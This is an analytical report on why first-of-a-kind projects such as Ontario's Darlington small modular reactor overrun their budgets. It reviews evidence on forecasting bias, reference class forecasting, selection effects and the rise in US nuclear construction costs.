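# Why first-of-a-kind projects overrun or fail: cognitive, institutional and physical causes, and which of them a superintelligent designer could remove

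## First-of-a-kind projects, overruns and the three kinds of cause

A first-of-a-kind project is one whose main technology or design nobody has built before at commercial or operational scale. The first plant, machine or spacecraft of a new kind usually costs more, takes longer and works worse than its planners expected. Three competing explanations are that people misjudge or misstate the cost, that institutions such as regulators, lenders and suppliers raise it, and that matter behaves in ways nobody could know before building.

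The Darlington New Nuclear Project in Ontario, Canada, is a current example. Its owner, the provincial utility Ontario Power Generation (OPG), plans to build four BWRX-300 reactors beside an existing nuclear station near Toronto. The BWRX-300 is a small modular reactor, which CA Energy Consulting (2026) defines as a fission reactor with less capacity than a traditional large unit and a design meant to be standardised. On 10 November 2026 OPG announced that the first unit would miss its C$7.7 billion budget and its target date of October 2030. According to World Nuclear News' *OPG set to revise timeline and cost of first SMR unit* (2026), OPG attributed this to "ongoing engineering" by the reactor's vendor, GE Vernova Hitachi, which was affecting construction and the supply chain. OPG gave no new figure or date, but expects to have largely finished a reassessment by mid-2027.

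The vendor's spokesperson gave a broader account, accepting that design maturity mattered but also pointing to "multiple interconnected contributions across engineering, procurement and construction", and to inflation and geopolitical risk (McClearn, 2026, *Darlington small modular reactor faces delay and cost overruns, prompting OPG assessment*). Canada's energy minister, Tim Hodgson, called the setback "a reality in all first-of-a-kind projects" (nuclear-news, 2026, *Ottawa stands by Darlington small modular reactor amid delays and rising costs*). His remark leaves open which of the conditions that accompany being first raise the cost.

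The BWRX-300 is only partly new. According to OPG's *Darlington New Nuclear Program Overview* (2025), it uses fuel that regulators have already licensed and draws on an earlier certified design. But nobody has built the whole arrangement, a 300-megawatt plant in which water circulates through the core without pumps. OPG calls all four units "first-of-a-kind", though only the first fits the definition above.

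### What an overrun is measured against

An overrun is the actual cost or time minus the baseline, which is an estimate with a stated date and scope. Costs are in constant prices, which exclude general inflation.

Darlington's baseline is the estimate that OPG's board approved on 6 March 2025. OPG's *Darlington New Nuclear Program Costs and In-Service Amounts* (2025) divides the total of C$7,698 million into C$5,097 million for the work itself, C$1,436 million of contingency and C$1,165 million of interest. *Ontario's Darlington SMR project to cost nearly $21-billion, significantly higher than expected* (McClearn, 2025) divides it into C$6.1 billion for the first unit and C$1.6 billion for cooling-water tunnels, administrative buildings and other works that all four units will share. Comparing the final cost of both parts with the C$6.1 billion alone would overstate any overrun by C$1.6 billion.

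The budget also includes C$485 million for expected price rises. If general prices rise faster than OPG expected, the cost in dollars will exceed the budget even with no overrun in constant prices. This matters because the vendor names inflation among the causes it gives.

The date of the estimate can matter even more. OPG (2025) told its regulator, the Ontario Energy Board, that one of its smaller nuclear projects would cost C$48.2 million, 126% more than an earlier estimate of C$21.3 million. OPG had made the earlier estimate from a conceptual design, before it had finished preliminary engineering or defined the scope of work. Measured against an estimate made a year or two later, the rise would presumably have been much smaller.

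Cost engineers call this difference project definition, meaning how much engineering and site-specific information exists when someone makes the estimate. Their association, AACE International, grades estimates from Class 5, the most conceptual, to Class 1. OPG rated the Darlington estimate Class 3 overall, with 73% of the costs at that level or better and 27% at Class 4. Under the association's general standard for process plants, the upper limit for a Class 3 estimate is 10% to 30% above the estimate. Under its 2022 standard for nuclear plants, the upper limit is 20% to 60% above. OPG checked its estimate against both and adopted the narrower range, citing the maturity of its planning. On the full C$7.7 billion, the highest limit is about C$10.0 billion under the general standard and C$12.3 billion under the nuclear one. A final cost of C$11 billion would therefore exceed the range OPG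 adopted but fall within the range written for its own industry.

### A wrong forecast, an excess cost and a technical failure

News reports tend to confuse three different outcomes: the forecast was wrong, the project cost more than it needed to, or what was built does not work. An overrun is evidence only that the forecast was wrong.

Judging whether a plant cost more than it needed to requires comparing it with a cheaper way of getting the same plant, and OPG's own plan provides one. The budget for all four units is C$20.9 billion, including C$6.1 billion for the first and C$13.2 billion for the last three, or C$4.4 billion each. The gap of C$1.7 billion is rough because the estimates for the later units are less mature. OPG expected the first unit to cost more and budgeted for it, so none of the gap counts towards an overrun. In May 2025, when nothing had gone over budget, independent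 observers McClearn consulted already thought the official price was too high for the reactor to spread widely. The vendor's parent company, GE Vernova, also wants a lower price. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in December 2026 that only about 10% of the project's costs so far came from factory production, with the rest incurred on site. Howland (2026), in *GE Vernova sees 5-10 year window for getting SMR costs down*, reported that Strazik wants the factory share to reach 50% and has given the company five to ten years to make such reactors affordable without subsidy.

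A performance shortfall is the gap between what a finished plant was designed to produce and what it actually produces. Darlington's first unit is designed to produce 300 megawatts, and nobody can measure any shortfall until the reactor runs. Whether a project meets its budget is a poor guide to how well the plant will perform. OPG (2026) reported that the last of the four older reactors it refurbished at the same site returned to service in March 2026, ahead of schedule, and that the project was below its C$12.8 billion budget. OPG also reported that the station's capability rate in the first half of that year was 88.0, against 99.8 at its unrefurbished Pickering station. The capability rate measures how much of its potential output a station can supply. Planned maintenance may explain some or all of the difference.

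Suppose that OPG's board had known the true final cost in March 2025 and approved exactly that sum. There would be no overrun, but the reactor would cost just as much and work just as well or badly. A perfect forecast corrects the estimate but does not by itself reduce the excess cost or prevent technical failure. It could still save money by changing the board's decision. A board that saw the true figure might have cancelled the project or waited for more drawings, and waiting might have made the plant cheaper.

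### A test for sorting causes

The three explanations correspond to three kinds of cause. A cognitive cause is a wrong belief, an oversight or a false statement about something that someone could have known at the time. An institutional cause is a rule, financing term, contract, supplier or organisation that would have added cost or delay even if everyone had judged correctly. A physical cause is a fact about how materials, machines or sites behave that nobody could have learned without building or testing.

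Three questions help to sort a given loss:

1. Could someone have known the relevant fact when the owner set the baseline? If so, the cause is at least partly cognitive.
2. If everyone had known it, would rules, money or suppliers still have caused the loss? If so, the cause is at least partly institutional.
3. Could only a test or a build have revealed it? If so, the cause is physical.

How a cause is classified depends on which outcome it explains. Suppose a vendor has too few engineers and the owner doesn't notice. Had the owner noticed, it would have set a later date and a larger budget, so the cause of the overrun is cognitive. But the shortage would still have slowed the work, so the cause of the excess cost is institutional. The same shortage therefore falls into two categories, which is one reason percentage shares of blame need not add up to 100.

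### Darlington's stated causes

OPG's main stated cause, unfinished engineering, looks cognitive at first, because people in an office can check how complete a set of drawings is. The vendor's staff were in a position to know how complete these were, and since January 2023 the vendor had been party to the joint project agreement, under which the partners planned together. OPG had told Canada's nuclear safety regulator that it expected the scope of a first-of-a-kind deployment to evolve during development. nuclear-news' *Who'll pay for overruns on the Darlington small modular reactor* (2026), a repost of an article from *The Globe and Mail*, notes that builders at Flamanville in France and Vogtle in the United States also started before the design was complete, and that both projects went far over budget. Barnard (2026) argues in *Ontario's SMR Is Late And Over Budget. The Failure Was Predictable*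 that the error was to start building before the engineering was mature enough.

The sequence of events supports him. The board approved the budget in March 2025. OPG says it substantially completed the "standard plant design", the engineering common to every BWRX-300, in December 2025. Construction officially began in April 2026. Experts told *The Globe and Mail* that a standard design is very different from a detailed one, which fixes every pipe, cable, duct and weld. OPG started construction without a detailed set of plans, nuclear-news reports. By then the project was spending roughly C$100 million a month. At that rate, the entire contingency equals about fourteen months of spending.

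OPG did check the vendor's design and judged it "sufficiently complete" for construction planning and procurement. An outside consultancy also found OPG's estimating procedures effective, but its review covered procedures and governance and did not test whether the drawings were ready. Even when planners know that engineering work remains, they cannot be sure how long it will take if nobody has finished the design before.

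It is also unclear whether better knowledge would have changed what anyone did. The Ontario government had backed the choice of reactor in 2021, expanded the plan to four units in 2023 and authorised construction in 2025, with the promise of the first such reactor in the G7. If OPG would have started on the same day even if it had known about all the missing drawings, the political timetable caused the loss, so the cause is institutional. If some of the missing design depends on test results, part of the cause is physical. Neither company has published a list of the design work that remains, so the test cannot clearly classify the cause that OPG puts first.

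The supply of engineers is easier to classify. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule*, argues that the vendor's design staff are stretched across several projects and that some of the most experienced have left for start-ups. One competing project is at Clinch River in Tennessee, where American regulators licensed construction of the same model in September 2026 (GE Vernova, *NRC issues first U.S. construction permit for a BWRX-300 small modular reactor*, 2026). Foreknowledge would not have produced more engineers, so the shortage is an institutional cause of the excess cost. The size of its effect is a guess, because Keefer infers the strain from outside the company, names two departures, and grants that these alone cannot explain the delay.

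The vendor's "geopolitical risks" fit the test badly. Under the test, a particular trade dispute or war is an institutional cause, because it affects the project through suppliers and prices and is not a fact about materials, machines or sites. That is defensible, but it puts an event that perhaps nobody could have foreseen in March 2025 in the same category as a licensing rule that has stood for decades.

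No one at OPG or the vendor has publicly named a physical surprise. Keefer comes closest, suggesting that boiling, coolant circulation and heat transfer "do not scale neatly" when engineers shrink a large reactor. If so, the cause is physical only where engineers could not have calculated these effects in advance, rather than where they simply had not done so yet.

One delay seems to lie outside the reactor. OPG had planned to finish drilling the tunnel for the plant's water intake by 31 October 2026, but by 10 November drilling had not begun. The budget assigns the engineering of the cooling-water works to a different partner, AtkinsRéalis. Neither OPG nor its partners have said why the tunnel is late or whether it will delay the reactor, but the slip gives some support to the vendor's claim that its drawings are not the only cause of delay.

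### Lies and design oversights

Strategic misrepresentation is hard to classify under these definitions. Researchers who study project estimates use the term for deliberate understatement to win approval or funding, and distinguish it from optimism bias, which is honest but systematic underestimation of cost, time and difficulty. It sounds odd to call a lie about cost a cognitive cause, because the liar knows the truth and has an institutional motive: lying helps only where a low figure attracts money. Under the definitions above, the lie still counts as cognitive because it is a false statement about something knowable, and an honest figure would have removed the forecast error. The incentive to lie is institutional, and a reformer would have to deal with it separately.

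Nothing on the public record shows that anyone lied about Darlington, but the record does show how hard it is for outsiders to tell deception from honest error. In May 2025 the Ontario government reported that OPG had "completed their engineering and design work" for the first reactor, seven months before OPG's date for substantially completing the standard design. Loose wording would explain the discrepancy as well as an intent to mislead would.

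A design oversight is a cognitive cause but not an estimating error. Keefer describes how a late change to an earthquake calculation can force changes to structural supports, pipe routes and equipment layouts. If the original calculation left out something the engineers could have known, the cause is cognitive, even though the estimator may have priced the drawings correctly. The mistake can lead to excess cost through rework, or to a performance shortfall if nobody catches it. A forecaster who knew how often such changes occur could have budgeted for the rework, but the owner would still have paid for it.

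## The case that estimates are wrong from the start

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, argues that forecasters could nearly always find out how often similar projects run into trouble, but almost never account for this in their estimates. On this view, a project goes over budget because its budget was already too low when it was approved.

In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue that the root cause of overruns is bias, which leads planners to underestimate a project's scope (what it is supposed to build). The missing scope then has to be added during construction, which raises the cost. They accept that scope changes, complexity, difficult ground and bad weather all cause overruns, but planners have met these problems before and still allow too little for them. Nobody can foresee which problem will hit a given tunnel, but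 the records of earlier tunnels show that some problem usually will, and how much such problems have added to the cost.

### The 2002 study

The evidence for this argument began with transport projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion altogether. It compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, in constant prices. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%. Rail projects had the largest average overrun and roads the smallest. Estimates did not become more accurate over the 70 years studied.

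Flyvbjerg and colleagues then argued by elimination. If estimates were wrong only because forecasting is hard, they reasoned, they would be too high about as often as too low, and would improve with data and practice. Honest optimism could explain why the errors fall on one side, but they thought it implausible that a whole profession would stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from its results. The remaining explanation was self-interest, since promoters gain when a low estimate wins approval and are rarely penalized when it turns out to be wrong. They concluded that lying explains the pattern best, but said that final proof would require interviewing forecasters from many projects.

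### Telling optimism from lying

Research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gives a reason to doubt that a profession would learn. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) summarises their work on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate the cost, duration and risk of their plans and to overestimate the benefits. People do this because they take an "inside view", forecasting from the details of their own plan, rather than an "outside view", which starts from how similar undertakings turned out. Kahneman and Tversky found that experts as well as laypeople make such errors of judgement, and that the errors stay persuasive even to someone who knows about them.

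Kahneman's own example is a team he joined in Israel to write a school curriculum. The members each wrote down how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, to recall similar teams. He said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years. The expert had the relevant experience but did not use it until someone asked. If that is typical, 70 years without improvement in estimates is weaker evidence of lying than was argued in the 2002 study.

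In 2002, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause, but by 2006 he treated optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as complementary. In 2018, he and his colleagues named psychological and political bias together as the root cause. Both produce estimates that are too low, so the size of an overrun cannot distinguish between them.

Researchers therefore have to look for other signs. Flyvbjerg expects optimism to dominate where political pressure is weak, and misrepresentation where promoters compete for scarce money. Honest forecasters should also improve when they get better information. In one experiment, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings 20% lower. A city competing for a national grant has no interest in correcting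 its figures, because it would lose to cities that did not correct theirs.

The most direct evidence that forecasters lie comes from their own confessions. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed planners, consultants and officials who had worked on public transport forecasts. One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering the cost figures and raising the passenger figures to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and his collaborators later heard similar things in interviews, including from one planner who said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." These interviews show that some forecasters lie but not how many, because Wachs covered few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

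Without a confession, the same facts usually fit both deception and honest error. When Eurotunnel, the company that owns the Channel Tunnel, sold shares in 1987, its directors told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the directors' statement deception because the prospectus presented a best case as the expected one, but directors who believed their own engineers would have written the same thing.

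### Reference class forecasting

If bias enters through the planner's judgement of the plan, one remedy is to rely less on that judgement. Reference class forecasting, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed and Flyvbjerg turned into a working procedure, has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one for a fair comparison.
2. Work out the overrun on each and arrange the results from lowest to highest.
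3. Place the new project in that distribution, and raise its estimate by enough to give the desired chance of staying within budget.

Suppose a planner estimates that a plant will cost £100 million, and that ten similar plants had overruns of −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 120%. The planner can use these overruns to set a budget without predicting what might go wrong with this particular plant. The median overrun is 17.5%, so a budget of about £118 million gives an even chance of being enough. Eight of the ten plants had overruns of 45% or less, so £145 million gives roughly an 80% chance. The average overrun is 30%, higher than the median because one plant more than doubled in cost. A government with many projects can budget for the average, since savings on some will pay for overruns on others. The owner of a single plant can't offset an overrun this way and needs the £145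 million.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2003 and 2004. It publishes standard percentages, called uplifts, that promoters must add to their estimates. The table compares the original uplifts with the average overruns from the 2002 study.

| Type of project | Average overrun, 2002 study | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
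|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20% | 15% | 32% |

The first recorded use of the uplifts was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, making about £320 million. Ove Arup, the engineering firm that reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the 57% rail uplift instead and got £400 million.

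The last step leaves room for judgement, because a planner may argue that the project is safer than others in its class. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which Flyvbjerg wrote with Alexander Budzier as an expert witness, advises allowing such an adjustment only on objective evidence, since otherwise the optimism returns.

The tram ended up costing more than Ove Arup's forecast. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction researchers who published a long attack on Flyvbjerg's work in 2018, took this as a failure of the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that with an 80% forecast, one project in five will still go over budget, and that the promoters had in any case gone back to conventional estimating. This defence is sound for a single tram, but it means that testing the method requires a large set of forecasts.

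Park (2021) assembled such a set in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, with 107 major projects in Britain and the United States. The average British overrun fell from 38% before the government adopted the method to 5% afterwards. British projects also beat their target rate for finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects, whose planners did not use the method, missed it by 17%.

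The fall from 38% to 5% is hard to interpret. Departments had discarded their records of the earlier projects, so Park took the 38% from a 2002 review of large public procurement in general, and the two averages may describe different kinds of project. Adding the uplift to budgets could also produce most of the drop, even if costs stayed the same. A road estimated at £100 million that ends up costing £138 million has an overrun of 38%. With the standard 32% uplift, its budget would have been £132 million and its overrun 5%. If Park's later baselines include the uplift, the forecasts improved, but the projects need not have become cheaper. They could even have become more expensive, since Flyvbjerg concedes that contractors may spend a reserve because it is there.

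The uplifts have also sometimes been too small. According to an LSE blog article on HS2, Britain's new high-speed railway, costs rose far beyond even the upper limit that officials had set after adjusting for optimism. One suggested reason is that policymakers anchor on the unadjusted figure and do not want to move far from it.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers on the method. Most of the comparisons it describes favour the method over conventional estimating, but a study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to switch, perhaps because the existing estimates were already fairly accurate. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that reference classes gave the best forecasts early in a project, while simple regression did better once the design was finished. This would make sense if knowledge of the project itself becomes more useful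 as the project is better defined.

### The dispute over baselines and samples

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the 2002 study inflated overruns by measuring them from the estimate at the decision to build, and that researchers should measure from the budget at contracting instead. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the right baseline depends on the question. Overruns against the contract budget measure how well contractors deliver what they promised, while overruns against the earlier estimate measure how well informed the decision-makers were.

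That answers the objection as far as forecasting goes, but measuring from an early baseline also counts later improvements to a project as overruns. The builders of the Blue Line light railway in Los Angeles added safer crossings, fences and pavements after the first estimate. Flyvbjerg responded in 2002 that promoters often leave such things out on purpose and add them once the project is safe from cancellation. Andalib and Mills (2026), in *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, give a case that supports him. The first estimate for the Oslo Opera House excluded rebuilding the surrounding roads, which the authorities later did as a separate project that cost more than the opera house.

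The critics also called the 258 projects unrepresentative. The 2002 paper had already acknowledged this, since it used every project with usable data rather than a random sample. It argued that the true figures are probably worse, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reason to withhold theirs. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results, although a larger sample gathered in the same way can have the same bias.

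Other data sets give different frequencies. A 2012 study that Love himself co-wrote found overruns on 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found overruns on 65% of the 51 projects it researched by hand. It found them on only 34% of the projects in a consultancy's database of 542, after removing 56 extreme cases and assuming that projects without early cost data had no early overruns. The claim that nine projects in ten go over budget therefore depends on the sample and the baseline, though large overruns are common in all of these sources.

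Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that "no evidence at all" supported the claim that lying causes overruns. The interviews by Wachs and others refute that. But the evidence for the rival explanation, that overruns come from complexity and changes in scope, is also weak. Andalib and Mills examined 108 studies of overruns and found that 66 relied on asking people in the industry to rate or rank possible causes. A project manager asked to explain an overrun is more likely to mention the ground conditions than a dishonest budget.

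### How honest estimates can produce overruns

A different objection is to the 2002 study's reasoning. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that unbiased estimates still lead to one-sided overruns if decision-makers use them to choose between projects.

Suppose ten tunnels would each cost £100 million to build. The estimators are honest but imprecise, and they put five of the tunnels at £80 million and five at £120 million. The average estimate is right. A government with money for five tunnels picks the five that look cheapest, and every one of them runs 25% over budget. The other five would have come in 17% under budget, but nobody builds them, so those errors never appear in the records.

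Real projects differ in their true costs and benefits, which weakens the effect. To measure how much of it remains, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 proposed Swedish road and rail investments and treated the listed costs and benefits as true. They added random errors, then selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects overran by about 15% on average. At 50%, the average overrun was about 30%, close to the average in the 2002 study. Overruns were larger when a smaller share of projects was selected. With a standard deviation of 40% and only one candidate in ten selected, costs exceeded estimates by almost 40%.

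These simulations show that selection could produce overruns as large as those researchers observe, but not that it did. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeated the original reasoning that honest estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low. That is true across all estimates, but not necessarily among those that win approval.

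Selection can produce an overrun even when no estimator lies, but the overrun is still foreseeable. In the tunnel example, a finance ministry with records of earlier rounds would know that the winning projects usually cost 25% more than their estimates. It could not know the error in any one estimate, but it could correct for the average error among winners, so approving the budgets without that correction is still a cognitive cause of the overrun. A reference class corrects for this automatically, because it consists of projects that won approval. However, it does not improve the choice of projects, because adding the same percentage to all ten tunnel estimates leaves their ranking unchanged.

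### When the estimates go up

In Swedish road and rail projects, most of the cost increase appears before the final go-ahead. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed projects through the national investment plans from 2010 to 2022. The estimated cost rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first inclusion in a plan and when it was ready for construction. For 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average only 4% above the estimate at the final go-ahead.

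The 4% is hard to reconcile with the view that planners are incurably optimistic, because the same profession made both the early and the late estimates. Its estimates were about right on average once it had a detailed design and knew the soil conditions. The 60% is more favourable to Flyvbjerg, who notes in his 2018 reply that the real decision to build often comes well before the formal one. Swedish governments can cancel a project at each of three stages but rarely do, so in practice the decision rests on the early, uncertain estimate.

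The increases were also very uneven. Costs rose by 20% or less on half of the projects, and the most common change was close to zero, but on a minority costs rose enormously. So early estimators seem to give the most likely cost of a project. When a few projects go badly wrong and none goes equally well, the most likely cost is lower than the average cost. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the British transport department's later review of its uplifts, similarly finds that conventional methods get the midpoint or the most likely value about right. An estimator can therefore be honest about the typical case and still produce budgets that are too low in total.

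Eliasson puts the main blame on early commitment. Once cancellation is unlikely, managers have less reason to look for a cheaper design, and landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can demand expensive additions. Those additions are an institutional cause of excess cost, and a higher initial estimate would not prevent them. Eliasson does not rule out optimism or lying. He notes that the Swedish Transport Administration has little to gain from low estimates, since its budget does not depend on them, but that local promoters do have a motive to keep estimates low.

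Pedestrian Observations' *Do Costs Run Over or Are They Underestimated?* (2021) argues that when politicians vote yes or no on a complete public transport design, outsiders have fewer opportunities to extract extras, and the project actually costs less. Andalib and Mills describe 12 Norwegian projects with exceptionally high overruns, whose costs grew by about 350% before implementation and by about 45% during it. They conclude that optimism and misrepresentation, where they matter at all, matter mainly before construction.

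### Software as a test

Software projects give a rough idea of how large overruns can get without physical surprises. A program has no ground conditions or untested alloys, yet Cantarelli and colleagues list an average overrun of 73% for information technology, compared with 40% for rail. The original British guidance suggested uplifts of 10% to 200% for software development.

The 73% average for software reflects more than bias. Clients change their minds about what they want, and new programs have to work with old ones that nobody fully understands. Programmers also learn a great deal by running the code. This report classes the surprises they find as cognitive because they could in principle have predicted them by reading the code, but in practice such surprises can be as hard to foresee as a leaking valve. Subtracting the software figure from a reactor's overrun would not isolate the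 physical causes, because the averages come from different studies and a planner's bias may cause a larger overrun on a project where more can go wrong.

Flyvbjerg has a harder time explaining why overruns vary so much between types of project. Cantarelli and colleagues report, from one of his own books, that average overruns across 25 project types range from 1% to 238%. Planners in one industry are unlikely to be hundreds of times more optimistic than planners in another, so something about the projects must differ, such as their technology, their size or the institutions around them. Flyvbjerg can reply that bias consists in ignoring risks, so it leads to the largest overruns where the risks are largest. That reply is reasonable, but it means that bias and risk cause the overrun together, which weakens the case for calling either one the root cause.

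### From railways to new technology

Most of this evidence comes from technologies that engineers already understood. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed figures for several hundred other projects, including power plants, dams and aerospace systems, and found them at least as prone to underestimation. The supersonic airliner Concorde, a first of its kind, cost 12 times the forecast. But Flyvbjerg accepts that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology, and he defends the method partly by arguing that most projects are new only to the people building them.

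The central argument carries over in part, because an owner who cannot know which component of a new reactor will fail can still know that first reactors tend to cost more than planned. Even if the failure has a physical cause, making no allowance for it is a cognitive error. But the owner cannot use road and rail data to work out how large the allowance should be. The 2004 uplift for roads was based on 172 finished projects. A class of first-of-a-kind reactors might contain only ten, built decades apart to different designs, so the 80% figure would depend on the two or three worst. RAND's study of pioneer process plants, described in a later section, addressed this problem by measuring how novel each plant was.

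*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) sets out a five-step version of the method that suits uncertain projects better. The planner makes an intuitive estimate, then moves it towards the class average, going further if such estimates have been less reliable. Suppose the class average is an overrun of 40% and the planner expects 10%. If planners' predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with outcomes, the corrected figure is 40 + 0.6 × (10 − 40), or 22%. If the correlation is only 0.2, as it might be for a new technology that planners know less about, the corrected figure is 34%.

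The effect of selection should also be strongest for first-of-a-kind projects, because estimates are least precise for designs that nobody has built. In simulations by Eliasson and Fosgerau, overruns grew as estimates became less precise. A government that chooses the reactor with the lowest estimated cost from several untried designs is likely to choose one whose designers have underestimated its cost, even if all the designers are honest.

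Allowances can be modest even for a nuclear reactor. At Darlington in Ontario, OPG's contingency is 28% of the sum it set aside for the work itself. The original British guidance would have added 32% to the estimate for an ordinary road to give an 80% chance of staying within budget. This comparison is rough, because OPG may have included some risks in the cost of the work.

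## The case that rules, finance and suppliers raise the cost

People who blame institutions argue that regulators, lenders, contracts and suppliers account for most of a reactor's high cost, which even a perfect forecast would not reduce. Their best evidence comes from the United States, where utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s and 1970s and the government kept detailed records of what the parts cost. The average overrun on plants begun after 1970 was 241%, excluding interest.

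### Where the money went

The US Department of Energy sponsored a series of cost estimates for a plant with a Westinghouse four-loop reactor. The estimates divided the cost into 61 accounts, such as the turbine, the containment building and site supervision. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) compared the accounts for 1976 with those for 1987, leaving out interest and general inflation. They calculated each account's share of the increase by dividing its rise by the rise in the total. For example, if the plant's cost rose by $500 per kilowatt and the turbine accounted for $50 of that, the turbine's share would be 10%.

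Indirect costs, meaning everything except materials, equipment and direct labour, made up 72% of the rise. Much of the increase was in design offices, site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The reactor model stayed the same throughout, so a more advanced reactor can't explain the rise.

*Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a compatible estimate that labour costs rose by 18.7% a year between 1976 and 1988, and material costs by 7.7%. At those rates, labour costs would multiply by almost eight over twelve years, and material costs by less than two and a half. More than half of the labour cost went on engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals. The estimate is weak confirmation, because it comes from United Engineers and Constructors, which also compiled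 the government's database.

Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of one building, the containment, which is an airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost depends on the amounts of steel and concrete, their prices, workers' wages and how much workers install per hour. When several of these change at once, their effects multiply, so the researchers used logarithms to divide the total change in cost among them. If hours per tonne double and wages rise by half, for example, labour costs triple. Slower work accounts for ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the increase, and higher wages account for the other 37%.

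The design of the containment did not change between 1976 and 1987, but workers came to install about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour, which caused most of the rise in cost. Productivity in American construction generally fell far less, by about 14% over the period studied. After 1987 the main cause was the new design of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, which relies on natural air flow to cool its containment and therefore requires a free-standing steel shell five times as thick as before.

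The researchers attribute roughly 30% of the containment's cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff interrupting work on site. That figure depends on their judgement of how much of the slowdown was due to inspectors and how much to new quality procedures or to poor management and low morale. The estimate also leaves out design changes that engineers made partly for safety. The containment accounted for only 3–4% of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so it is better evidence of how costs rise than of how much each cause adds to the cost of a whole plant.

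### The first plant was usually the cheapest

Official cost guidelines assume that nuclear plants get cheaper with repetition, typically by 1% to 10% each time installed capacity doubles. Across 107 American plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. That average could hide savings within a single design, so they looked separately at the four designs with more than eight gigawatts installed. Costs rose in all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three designs and among the cheapest in the fourth.

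This is evidence against technical novelty as the main cause of high costs. If surprises in an untried design were the main expense, the first plant should cost the most, and later plants should cost less as builders learn what to expect.

Being first may still have added to a plant's cost. If novelty added $500 million to the first plant of a design and rules added $200 million, but rules added $1 billion to the fifth, the fifth would cost more than the first even if its builders faced no surprises. The finding shows that something that grew over time outweighed whatever builders saved through experience. Plants of the same design also differed in details that may have raised the cost of later ones. In France, according to IFP, later plants of a given design tended to be cheaper, so costs do not have to rise with repetition.

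### Rules that change during construction

Until the 1990s, an American utility could start building with a basic safety analysis and an unfinished design. It applied for an operating licence when the plant was complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or its predecessor often changed the requirements during construction.

IFP explains how a late change disrupts work on site. If designers know that a pipe must pass through a beam, they include a hole in the beam's design. If the requirement arrives after the beam does, workers have to cut the hole by hand and perhaps reinforce the beam. If the beam can't take a hole, engineers must reroute the pipe, which disturbs other work nearby. Crews may have to stop in the meantime, and a nuclear site can employ 5,000 construction workers.

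The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, estimated that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, makes the most forceful argument that rules were to blame. It points to two sudden jumps in cost. The first followed a 1971 court ruling, Calvert Cliffs, that reactor licensing had to take account of a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for two years while officials rewrote their standards, and reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took more than two years longer. The second followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when part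 of a reactor core melted. Reactors that were under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and a median construction time 2.2 times as long.

The second comparison probably exaggerates the rules' effect. Projects already in trouble were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, and they would have cost more than average anyway. But Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the amount of material workers installed per hour dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980. A gradual loss of skill or morale would not explain such a sudden fall.

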